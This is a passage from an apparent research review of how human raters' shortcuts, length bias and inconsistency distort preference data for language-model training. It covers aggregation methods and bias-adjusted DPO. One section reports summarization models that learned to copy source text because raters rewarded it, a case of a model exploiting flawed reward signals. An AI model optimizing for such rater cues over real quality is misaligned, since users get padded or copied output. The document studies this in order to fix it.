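Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, generalized the finding into a postulate that the less motivated or able people are to think through arguments, the more they rely on simple cues, such as the number of arguments. Low ability has the same effect as low motivation in their account, so even a diligent rater would be expected to rely on cues when a question is beyond their knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), the quality of the arguments mattered most to readers with a personal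 stake, while the expertise of the source mattered most to readers without one.

The number of arguments has not always had this effect. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while uninvolved readers responded to how likable the writer was. The involved readers may have treated the extra arguments as extra evidence. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment with three or nine arguments of moderate quality, reports no significant main effect on any of its measures. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) argues that a long list of arguments makes its author look more expert but also more intent on persuading, and that these impressions can work against each other.

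All these experiments measured how much one message changed a reader's opinion, whereas a paid rater compares two answers and usually has no stake in either. The 1984 design is the most useful one to carry over because it varied amount and quality separately. If its findings hold for raters, careful raters would mark an answer down for weak padding, while hurried raters would reward it. The two kinds of rater would look much the same in data where longer answers are also better.

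### OpenAI's copying summarizers

In 2019, OpenAI researchers came to suspect that their raters were taking a shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how they tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters working through the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. Their instructions asked for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately and told them to mark down any summary containing information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying.

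After 60,000 of these choices, the tuned models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They copied selectively, for instance skipping greetings at the start of a post. The raters preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the first three sentences of the source, copied without any model, beat the tuned model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

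One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found 26 and 29 of the tuned model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Even raters who read every word could therefore have rewarded copying.

The other explanation is that some raters mainly looked for copied text, which takes much less time than checking a summary's claims. The researchers thought accuracy alone could not explain why raters so often preferred copied text to human-written summaries. They also blamed their practice of adding new labels during training, because the model might already have learned from a poor rater's choices by the time anyone identified that rater.

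The agreement rates fit the second explanation only loosely. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. If raters agree more with each other than with careful judges, they may share a rule that the judges don't use. But when the task was to pick the happiest continuation of a story, raters agreed less with each other (38%) than with the researchers (44%). The Reddit figure for agreement with the researchers is also uncertain. The 38% comes from the paper's appendix and has a margin of five points either way, while the main text gives 46%.

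### Closer supervision in 2020

The next year's project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, aimed to fix the labels. OpenAI recruited raters from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. That removed one reason to hurry, although new raters still had to meet a minimum speed. During paid training, raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and OpenAI kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant, without having seen the post. This made it hard to judge a summary without reading it. Raters could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room and on video calls.

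Raters in the 2020 project chose between two summaries instead of four, so the two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable. The table therefore also gives agreement beyond chance, calculated like kappa but assuming that each option is chosen equally often. The 2019 figures come from the appendix, and the 2020 figures are for pairs of summaries from one model.

| Who agrees | 2019, best of four | Beyond chance | 2020, better of two | Beyond chance |
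|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with each other | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Raters with researchers | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between raters and researchers rose a great deal, from 0.28 to 0.54 even if the main text's 46% is used for 2019. In 2020, unlike in 2019, the raters agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, as one would expect if they were trying to apply the researchers' standard but making different mistakes.

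The raters also relied on visible cues no more than the researchers did. On the same kind of pairs, raters chose the summary with more copied text 58% of the time, compared with 62% for researchers. Raters chose the longer summary 54% of the time, and researchers 56%. But OpenAI had trained and selected these raters to agree with its researchers, so they would also have picked up any preference the researchers had for these cues.

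Copying also fell in the larger model, although the team measured it differently, as the share of a summary's pairs of neighboring words that also appear, in the same order, in the source. In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, tuning on human preferences lowered this share from 48.9% to 46.0% for Reddit summaries and from 56.9% to 51.2% for news articles. In the model with 1.3 billion, tuning raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for Reddit and from 59.5% to 64.8% for news. In 2019, tuning had increased copying every time.

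### Why the raters may not deserve the credit

The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of better rating. The later models were larger and had learned to imitate human-written summaries before preference training began. That earlier training could remove most of the copying without any change in the raters. In 2019 the researchers also tried starting from a model trained this way, with labels from the same pool of raters, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news.

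The 2020 team also changed the data. They removed many Reddit posts and kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because they had noticed that very short ones were usually poor. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit. More careful raters would explain that reversal, but so would better human-written summaries to compare against.

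On news articles, the closely supervised raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, giving them an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the summaries. The researchers suspected a mistake and went through the judgments. In 20 of 143 comparisons, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because it assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably. That weakens the argument from 2019, since a preference for copied news sentences does not show that raters were saving effort.

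Length explains much of that preference. The copied sentences were about 50% longer than the human-written summaries. The researchers estimated that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at the same length, which removes about four fifths of their lead.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" controls for length in its Reddit results by predicting raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal. This lowered the tuned models' win rate against human-written summaries by about five points, though the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the same-sized model trained only on human-written summaries. Not all of that third is spurious, because longer summaries can cover more of the post, and raters gave the tuned models especially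 high marks for coverage. The correction removes the benefit of this added coverage along with any reward for length itself, but it doesn't remove any reward for other cues.

Within the 2020 project, leaving out workers with low agreement did not improve the reward model.

OpenAI's next summarization project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), tried to deal with length by changing the question. Raters were asked to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to say which one used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments, but no second group used the old instructions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, giving a clear instruction about length takes much less work than supervising every rater more closely.

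### Workers who wrote reading tests

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, measured shortcuts directly by recording workers' time and keystrokes as they wrote. They paid 73 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and asked for hard questions that no one could answer without reading the passage.

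They then computed six signs of low effort for each worker:

- little time spent on a question;
- short questions or few keystrokes;
- putting the correct answer first among the options;
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage;
- reusing the same wording from question to question;
- copying text from the passage.

Since none of these signs proves that someone is taking shortcuts, the researchers also gave 49 of the workers a test of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Workers with more signs of low effort tended to do worse on the test, and a single score combining the signs had the strongest correlation with the results. The test is not a fully independent check, because the researchers had several ways of computing some of the signs and kept the ones that best matched it.

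Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether writers who take shortcuts produce questions that can be answered by shortcuts. They used models that were given only part of each question. One model, which was not given the passage, still answered 42% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such models did better on questions from workers with strong signs of low effort. Across all workers, however, time and effort predicted the models' success only weakly. The other signs, such as copying and putting the correct answer first, predicted it better. For raters, this suggests that a particular habit can leave a cue in the data even when the person isn't especially fast, and that timing alone would miss it.

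Finally, the researchers trained models on questions from the third of workers with the strongest signs of low effort, and tested them on everyone else's questions. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers, so the comparison group was average workers rather than especially careful ones.

| Sign used to pick the workers | Accuracy, low-effort workers | Accuracy, random workers |
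|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Little writing | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Correct answer first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Repeated wording | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copying | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Combined score | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Five of the seven comparisons show a loss of three to four points, and the other two show almost no difference. But some of the loss could come from a harder test. A model trained on the low-effort workers' questions is tested only on questions by the other workers, which were harder and more often required combining several sentences. A model trained on questions by random workers is tested on a mixture from both groups. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have had to test all the models on the same questions.

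The low-effort workers' questions were also more often invalid, for example because the passage did not contain the answer. Low effort was therefore associated with both unusable questions and questions that a shallow cue could solve, much as one would expect from the calculation about length.

The researchers could not predict when people would take shortcuts. Workers didn't take noticeably more of them on longer passages or after writing many questions, when they might have been tired. The shortcuts also weren't confined to a few people. While 68% of workers ranked in the top quarter on at least one of six measures, only 14% did so on four or more.

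These workers wrote text, whereas raters only label it. A writer who copies the answer from the passage creates both the cue and its link to the correct answer, while a rater who goes by length changes only which answer wins. The three or four points are therefore weak evidence of how much harm careless rating does. The method applies to raters better than the result does, because a labeling site can record each rater's time and choices. A rater's average over many comparisons can reveal a habit that no single label would. In this study, too, the signs of low effort predicted much more when averaged for each worker than when taken question by question.

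### Giving raters more or less time

Recent work on preference data warns about hurried raters and gives evidence that raters favor longer responses, but mostly treats the two separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes studies in which raters tended to choose the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully, or may go by length, tone or formatting. It also cites research on raters who give too much weight to the beginning of a response. It says that both kinds of careless vote add noise, but votes that follow length add a bias.

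*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the role of length by bringing raters back to pairs they had judged before. In the original pairs, the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, but raters chose it only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly weren't just picking the longer output. Twelve of them then made 300 new judgments in which the excellent output was paired with a longer, weaker one. *JudgmentBench* cautions that its analysis cannot separate a bias toward length from real differences in quality. The experiment varied length but not the time raters had.

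Researchers could test whether haste makes raters judge answers by their length by randomly assigning raters more or less time to compare the same pairs. Recording how long raters choose to take is not enough, because people decide quickly when one answer is obviously better, so their fastest labels may be their most accurate.

If less time made the careful rater in this section's opening calculation behave like the careless one, who uses length, agreement would fall from 86% to 69%, and the share of longer answers chosen would rise from 60% to 64%. If the extra errors were random slips instead, agreement would fall by the same amount, but the share of longer answers chosen would drop to 57%. A few thousand judgments in each condition would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of error.

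## The same raters asked twice, and what quality screening catches

Asking a rater the same question again is one way to test whether a label reflects a settled judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two public datasets because they suspect that many labels record no preference.

They draw on two lines of behavioral research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for cases where people have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form "constructed preferences", which they build on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, someone may choose A over B but then rate B higher.

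If raters with no opinion answer at random, their label errors shrink all of the model's weights together. Constructed preferences can instead lead the model to put weight on length, because length is one of the features raters notice easily.

### Finding repeats in two datasets

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and rate each reply on a slider, which the site recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Neither study was designed to ask anyone the same question twice.

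Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, and paired prompts from the same rater when their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

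Both figures include pairs in which the rater did nothing wrong. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In most of the others, the rater was doing the task as intended by giving different scores to different replies. In the paper's robustness check, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are classed as inconsistent. The larger pool probably includes the different replies that PRISM shows side by side for one prompt.

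The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, the prompts differ in ways that should affect the score, such as asking for students' personal details instead of only their grades. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful. A stricter count in the same paper finds 78 cases, or 11.6% of the observations, by including only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others.

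Two of the equivalent pairs show the difference between random and shared errors. For two versions of a question about finding flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would average out the random errors but not the shared ones. The reactor gap could come from wording alone, or raters may have thought that one request was more dangerous.

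### One greeting, three scores

For a closer look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One rater had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
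|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | The greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The classification depends mostly on the content of the exchange. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges count as non-attitudes because the researchers could think of no reason for a rater to have a preference about them. But a rater who made a mistake would leave the same pair of scores, so the counts are the researchers' interpretation of what raters were thinking.

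It is also unclear whether these raters were asked on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two replies from the same model together, and these can be identical. In one published case, the rater gave identical replies to a thank-you message scores of 100 and 50. This exchange comes from the middle of a conversation, so both copies may have been on the same screen. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, some raters may not have moved it.

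### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings. When they split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and that treating all raters alike makes the combined labels too permissive.

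Random answering could produce a correlation with this sign. A rater who moves the slider at random averages about 50, so if careful raters average more than 50, random ones will look lenient. On a set of mostly harmless prompts, random raters would look strict.

But random answering is unlikely to explain the size of the gap. The 14 prompt averages listed in the paper have a mean of 55. If that is typical of all 150 prompts, the less consistent half of raters would average only about 10 points below the other half even if they had answered every prompt at random. Li and colleagues also report an average of 6.6 for plainly harmless prompts, so at most 13% of those answers could have been random. At that rate the gap would be less than 2 points, unless raters guess much more often on borderline prompts.

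A better explanation may be the measure, which does not use repeated ratings. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it divides the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A low ratio means the rater scores the theme's prompts similarly. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from harmless to harmful, so a rater who distinguishes between prompts on the same theme can look inconsistent.

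Suppose a strict rater gives 100 to three quarters of all prompts and 0 to the rest, while a lenient rater gives 100 to only one quarter. Both would repeat every score if asked again. On a dangerous theme, the strict rater gives every prompt 100, for a ratio of 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to only the worse half, for a ratio of 1.33, and so looks less consistent. On mild themes the pattern reverses, so the net effect depends on which themes had enough prompts to be included.

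The paper also reports that, in a simulation with five raters per prompt and a cutoff of 50, filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The published figure seems to add both groups, although only the 17 prompts, or 11.3%, flip when the less consistent raters are filtered out. Many flips are expected anyway, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts.

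Filtering raters may also miss the main source of inconsistency. In the paper's statistical model, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes account for about half. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would help.

They also did not check whether inconsistent raters relied more on length. PRISM would be suitable for this check. Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to limit replies to 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings, but longer replies still received higher scores.

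### Checks that a length-follower passes

Attention checks, one of several standard ways developers screen raters, test whether someone is reading at all. Li and colleagues hid three instructions among their prompts, such as to give a rating between 40 and 60, and excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of them, so everyone in the analysis above had passed. If all three ranges were that wide, someone who moved the slider at random would pass about 1% of the time, but someone who guessed on only a fifth of the items would pass about 60% of the time.

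Known-answer questions are pairs where one answer is clearly better. The developer mixes them in to test judgment as well as attention, and removes raters who get too many of them wrong. Repeated pairs test whether raters agree with themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two answers were, showed some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. This exposes raters whose ratings depend on the answers' positions on the screen.

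A cheaper consistency check needs no repeats. As *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains, a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by the same criterion is inconsistent. The table shows how three imaginary raters would do on these tests:

| Rater | Correct when the better answer is longer | Correct when the better answer is shorter | Same choice on a repeat | Circular choices among three answers |
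|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads carefully, slips on 5% of pairs | 95% | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A rater who always picks the longer answer does better than a careful rater on every test except known-answer pairs where the shorter answer is better, so developers have to include such pairs deliberately. This rater would have looked nearly perfect on the original *JudgmentBench* pairs, where the better output was almost always longer.

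Even these pairs miss a rater who uses length only to settle close calls, because a known-answer question needs a clear answer. To catch this habit, a developer would need to give raters pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and check how often each rater picks the longer one.

Each rater also needs many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the measured self-agreement of a rater whose true rate is 75% will typically be about 10 percentage points too high or too low. Twenty repeats are enough to identify most raters who guess every time, but not to rank the rest.

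A dataset can also pass a consistency test as a whole. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, split its labels into random halves and found that the two halves gave almost the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97. If all the raters shared a preference for longer replies, it would show up in both halves and would not lower this figure.

### Estimating each rater's errors

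When several people label each item, a developer can estimate how reliable they are without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the usual method in 1979. They wanted to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers that sometimes disagreed, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) models each rater with a confusion matrix, where each entry is the probability $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ that rater $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. The model assumes that raters make errors independently given the truth.

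Neither the truth nor the matrices are known at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly adapted, $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose truth is $k$, and $z_{im}$ is rater $m$'s answer on item $i$. The first step uses the current matrices to estimate the truth for each item:

$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

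The second step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices:

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

It also resets $\pi_k$ to the average of $p_i(k)$. The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters compare 100 pairs of answers, labeled A and B. They all agree on 30 pairs. Rater 2 is alone in disagreeing on another 30, Rater 3 on 30 more, and Rater 1 on the last 10. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the truth, and suppose that A and B each win half of each group. The first confusion matrices are then:

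| Majority says | Rater 1 says A | Rater 1 says B | Rater 2 or 3 says A | Rater 2 or 3 says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When Rater 1 says A and the other two say B, the score for A is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0405$, and the score for B is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0245$. The probability of A is therefore 62%, so the model's more likely label is A, even though most raters chose B. After another round, the probability of A rises to about 75%.

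Dawid-Skene works well when its assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With three labels per item, majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%.

### When most raters follow length

Now suppose Rater 1 always picks the better answer, Raters 2 and 3 always pick the longer one, and the longer answer is better in 60 of the 100 pairs. The majority vote always goes to the longer answer. The first confusion matrices therefore show Raters 2 and 3 as perfect and Rater 1 as right only 60% of the time, and further rounds don't change this. The model gives Rater 1 the least weight and labels the longer answer as better in all 100 pairs, which is wrong for 40 of them.

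More pairs would not help. The wrong solution fits the votes better than the right one because it implies errors by only one rater instead of two.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) found in simulations that a large share of inaccurate raters harms methods that judge raters by consensus. But high average accuracy is not enough protection. *Snorkel* (2017) gives a limit on the error rate in the Dawid-Skene setting that holds only if raters are right more than half the time on average. The three raters in this example are right 73% of the time on average, but the guarantee fails because Raters 2 and 3 make the same errors.

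A developer could partly fix this by recording each vote as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. Raters 2 and 3 would then give the same answer every time, and a confusion matrix can represent that answer as uninformative about quality. The method would still need a second careful rater to compare with Rater 1 and a better starting point than the majority vote. With these changes, it would be close to directly estimating each rater's leaning toward length.

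### Training only on labels that raters agree on

Many teams discard pairs on which raters disagree. If all the raters choose by length when two answers are close in quality, and otherwise pick the better answer, they never disagree, so this filter removes none of the wrong labels.

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree removes many errors when raters go by length independently, but it also raises the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. Suppose each of three raters picks the longer answer 20% of the time regardless of quality and otherwise picks the better one, and that length and quality are unrelated. The raters always agree when the longer answer is better, but only 52% of the time when the shorter one is. Compared with using one rater's labels, keeping only unanimous pairs cuts wrong labels from 10% to 0.5%, but the longer answer wins in 66% of pairs instead of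 60%. The filter discards nearly half of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, which could have taught a model that longer isn't always better. This loss matters most for a model that measures quality poorly and therefore relies on length to judge it.

Agreement also tends to be higher on what raters can easily see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed much more on whether two answers were similar in form than on whether they were similar in meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. A filter based on agreement could therefore favor comparisons that raters decided by form.

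The most direct test of agreement filtering comes from robotics-style simulation. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run from people's comparisons of short clips. Fifty people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority verdict became the label. After removing 27 pairs that most people could not judge, the researchers trained on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or 100 with the lowest agreement. The table gives the results as a share of what the walker achieved when it trained on the true reward:

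| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High-agreement pairs did worse than a random selection on two tasks and only slightly better on the third, where the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Low-agreement pairs did worst on all three, so agreement was somewhat informative. Pairs that everyone agrees on may teach the model little because the answer is obvious.

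This experiment is not conclusive for language models. Each label was based on 50 votes, which left few random errors for a filter to remove, whereas preference datasets often have one label per pair. The experiment also covered only the first round of feedback. But in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, leaving out workers with low agreement also did not improve the reward model.

The later rounds of the walker experiment also show that raters can agree more while their labels stop improving the walker's performance. Fleiss's kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. But after the last round, the walker trained on human labels reached only 0.61 on the standing task, compared with 0.96 for one trained on labels computed from the true reward.

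A team can also filter by how strongly a rater felt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgments to train and test its model, because raters repeated those more reliably than the "slightly better" ones when asked again. This should reduce length bias if raters use length mainly to settle close calls, but not if length makes them feel sure.

### When working conditions affect everyone

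Raters could also share a bias for part of the day or for the length of a project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters prefer. They write the chance of preferring an answer as an average over raters' states $s$:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

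If rested raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time and tired raters choose it 70% of the time, an even mix of the two groups chooses it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels would score the longer answer 0.41 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, and an agreement check might miss it, as with any bias that raters share.

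Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, but they have no data yet on whether it happens. Testing it requires records of breaks, workload and what each rater saw earlier, which published datasets usually lack.

Developers could use repeated pairs to test whether fatigue biases raters toward longer answers, but they would need to change the conditions between the two judgments. Under the same conditions, switches toward the longer answer and away from it balance out on average, however biased the rater is. Raters could judge each pair once early in a shift and once late, with half of the pairs judged late first. If they switched to the longer answer in their late judgments more often than to the shorter one, this would show that fatigue adds a bias as well as noise.

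## Four raters per comparison: the MultiPref dataset

Repeated questions test whether raters agree with themselves, but comparing raters with each other requires separate votes from several people on the same pair. For a long time, public preference datasets had one label per pair or gave only a combined verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two of these datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences*.

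MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. The data include an identifier for each of the 227 raters, how clear each preference was, and how long each judgment took. About 26% of the judgments are ties, which leaves 30,847 votes for one answer or the other.

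Agreement between raters was low. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268, compared with about 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters. The two figures are not strictly comparable because MultiPref's raters could also call a tie and say how strong their preference was.

### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as contested if raters chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are contested. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted what seemed to divide the raters, allowing several causes per pair:

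| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
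| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other replies in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Zhang and colleagues' method cannot establish their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. They had only the answers and the votes, and neither shows whether a rater clicked the wrong answer by mistake. The errors in the table are mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters missed or minded less than others did. If a hurried rater chose the longer necklace answer without reading it, the pair would still count as a disagreement about length. The samples were also small, so each share could easily be off by ten percentage points.

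Length can be the most common cause of disagreement among raters even if most of them favor longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that in MultiPref, the longer answer gets 73% of the votes when it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Two raters who each independently chose the longer answer 73% of the time would still disagree on 39% of such pairs.

### How reward models score contested pairs

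Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One model learned from the majority verdict on each pair and another from every vote separately. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever answer it favored, on 500 held-out pairs:

| Type of pair | Number | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on every vote |
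|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 127 | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 141 | 66% | 58% |
| Contested | 178 | 80% | 66% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 74 | 82% | 69% |

Both models were as confident about contested pairs as about pairs on which raters agreed, but training on every vote did correct overconfidence on average. The model trained on every vote had an average confidence of 65% over all pairs, and the response it preferred matched the raters' votes 65% of the time. The model trained on majority verdicts had an average confidence of 76% but matched only 66% of the votes, because its training had counted a three-to-one majority the same as a unanimous vote.

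Some of the disagreement between raters depends on what the answers are like. Zhang and colleagues used a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. Given a contested pair, on which raters strongly disagreed, and an uncontested one, the model ranked the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could not have beaten guessing if the disagreement came only from slips that were equally common on every pair. Picking out contested pairs by their small score differences worked slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that raters did not disagree mainly because the answers were close in quality.

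### A bias parameter for each rater

Ferrara and colleagues published their method, BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), in September 2026. A developer first declares a feature that should not influence the model, such as length. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Rater $k$ has a bias $\theta_k$ toward the feature, which the method adds to the score difference inside the logistic function. With $h$ again standing for how far tuning has raised an answer's log-probability, the loss is

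$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Setting every $\theta_k$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. Training adjusts the language model and the biases together, and the developer then discards the biases.

The added term changes how much the model learns from each vote. If a rater who favors long answers chooses the longer one, the bias already explains part of that choice, so the vote counts for less. A vote for the shorter answer counts for more because it goes against the rater's bias. If both answers have the feature or neither does, the update is the same as in DPO.

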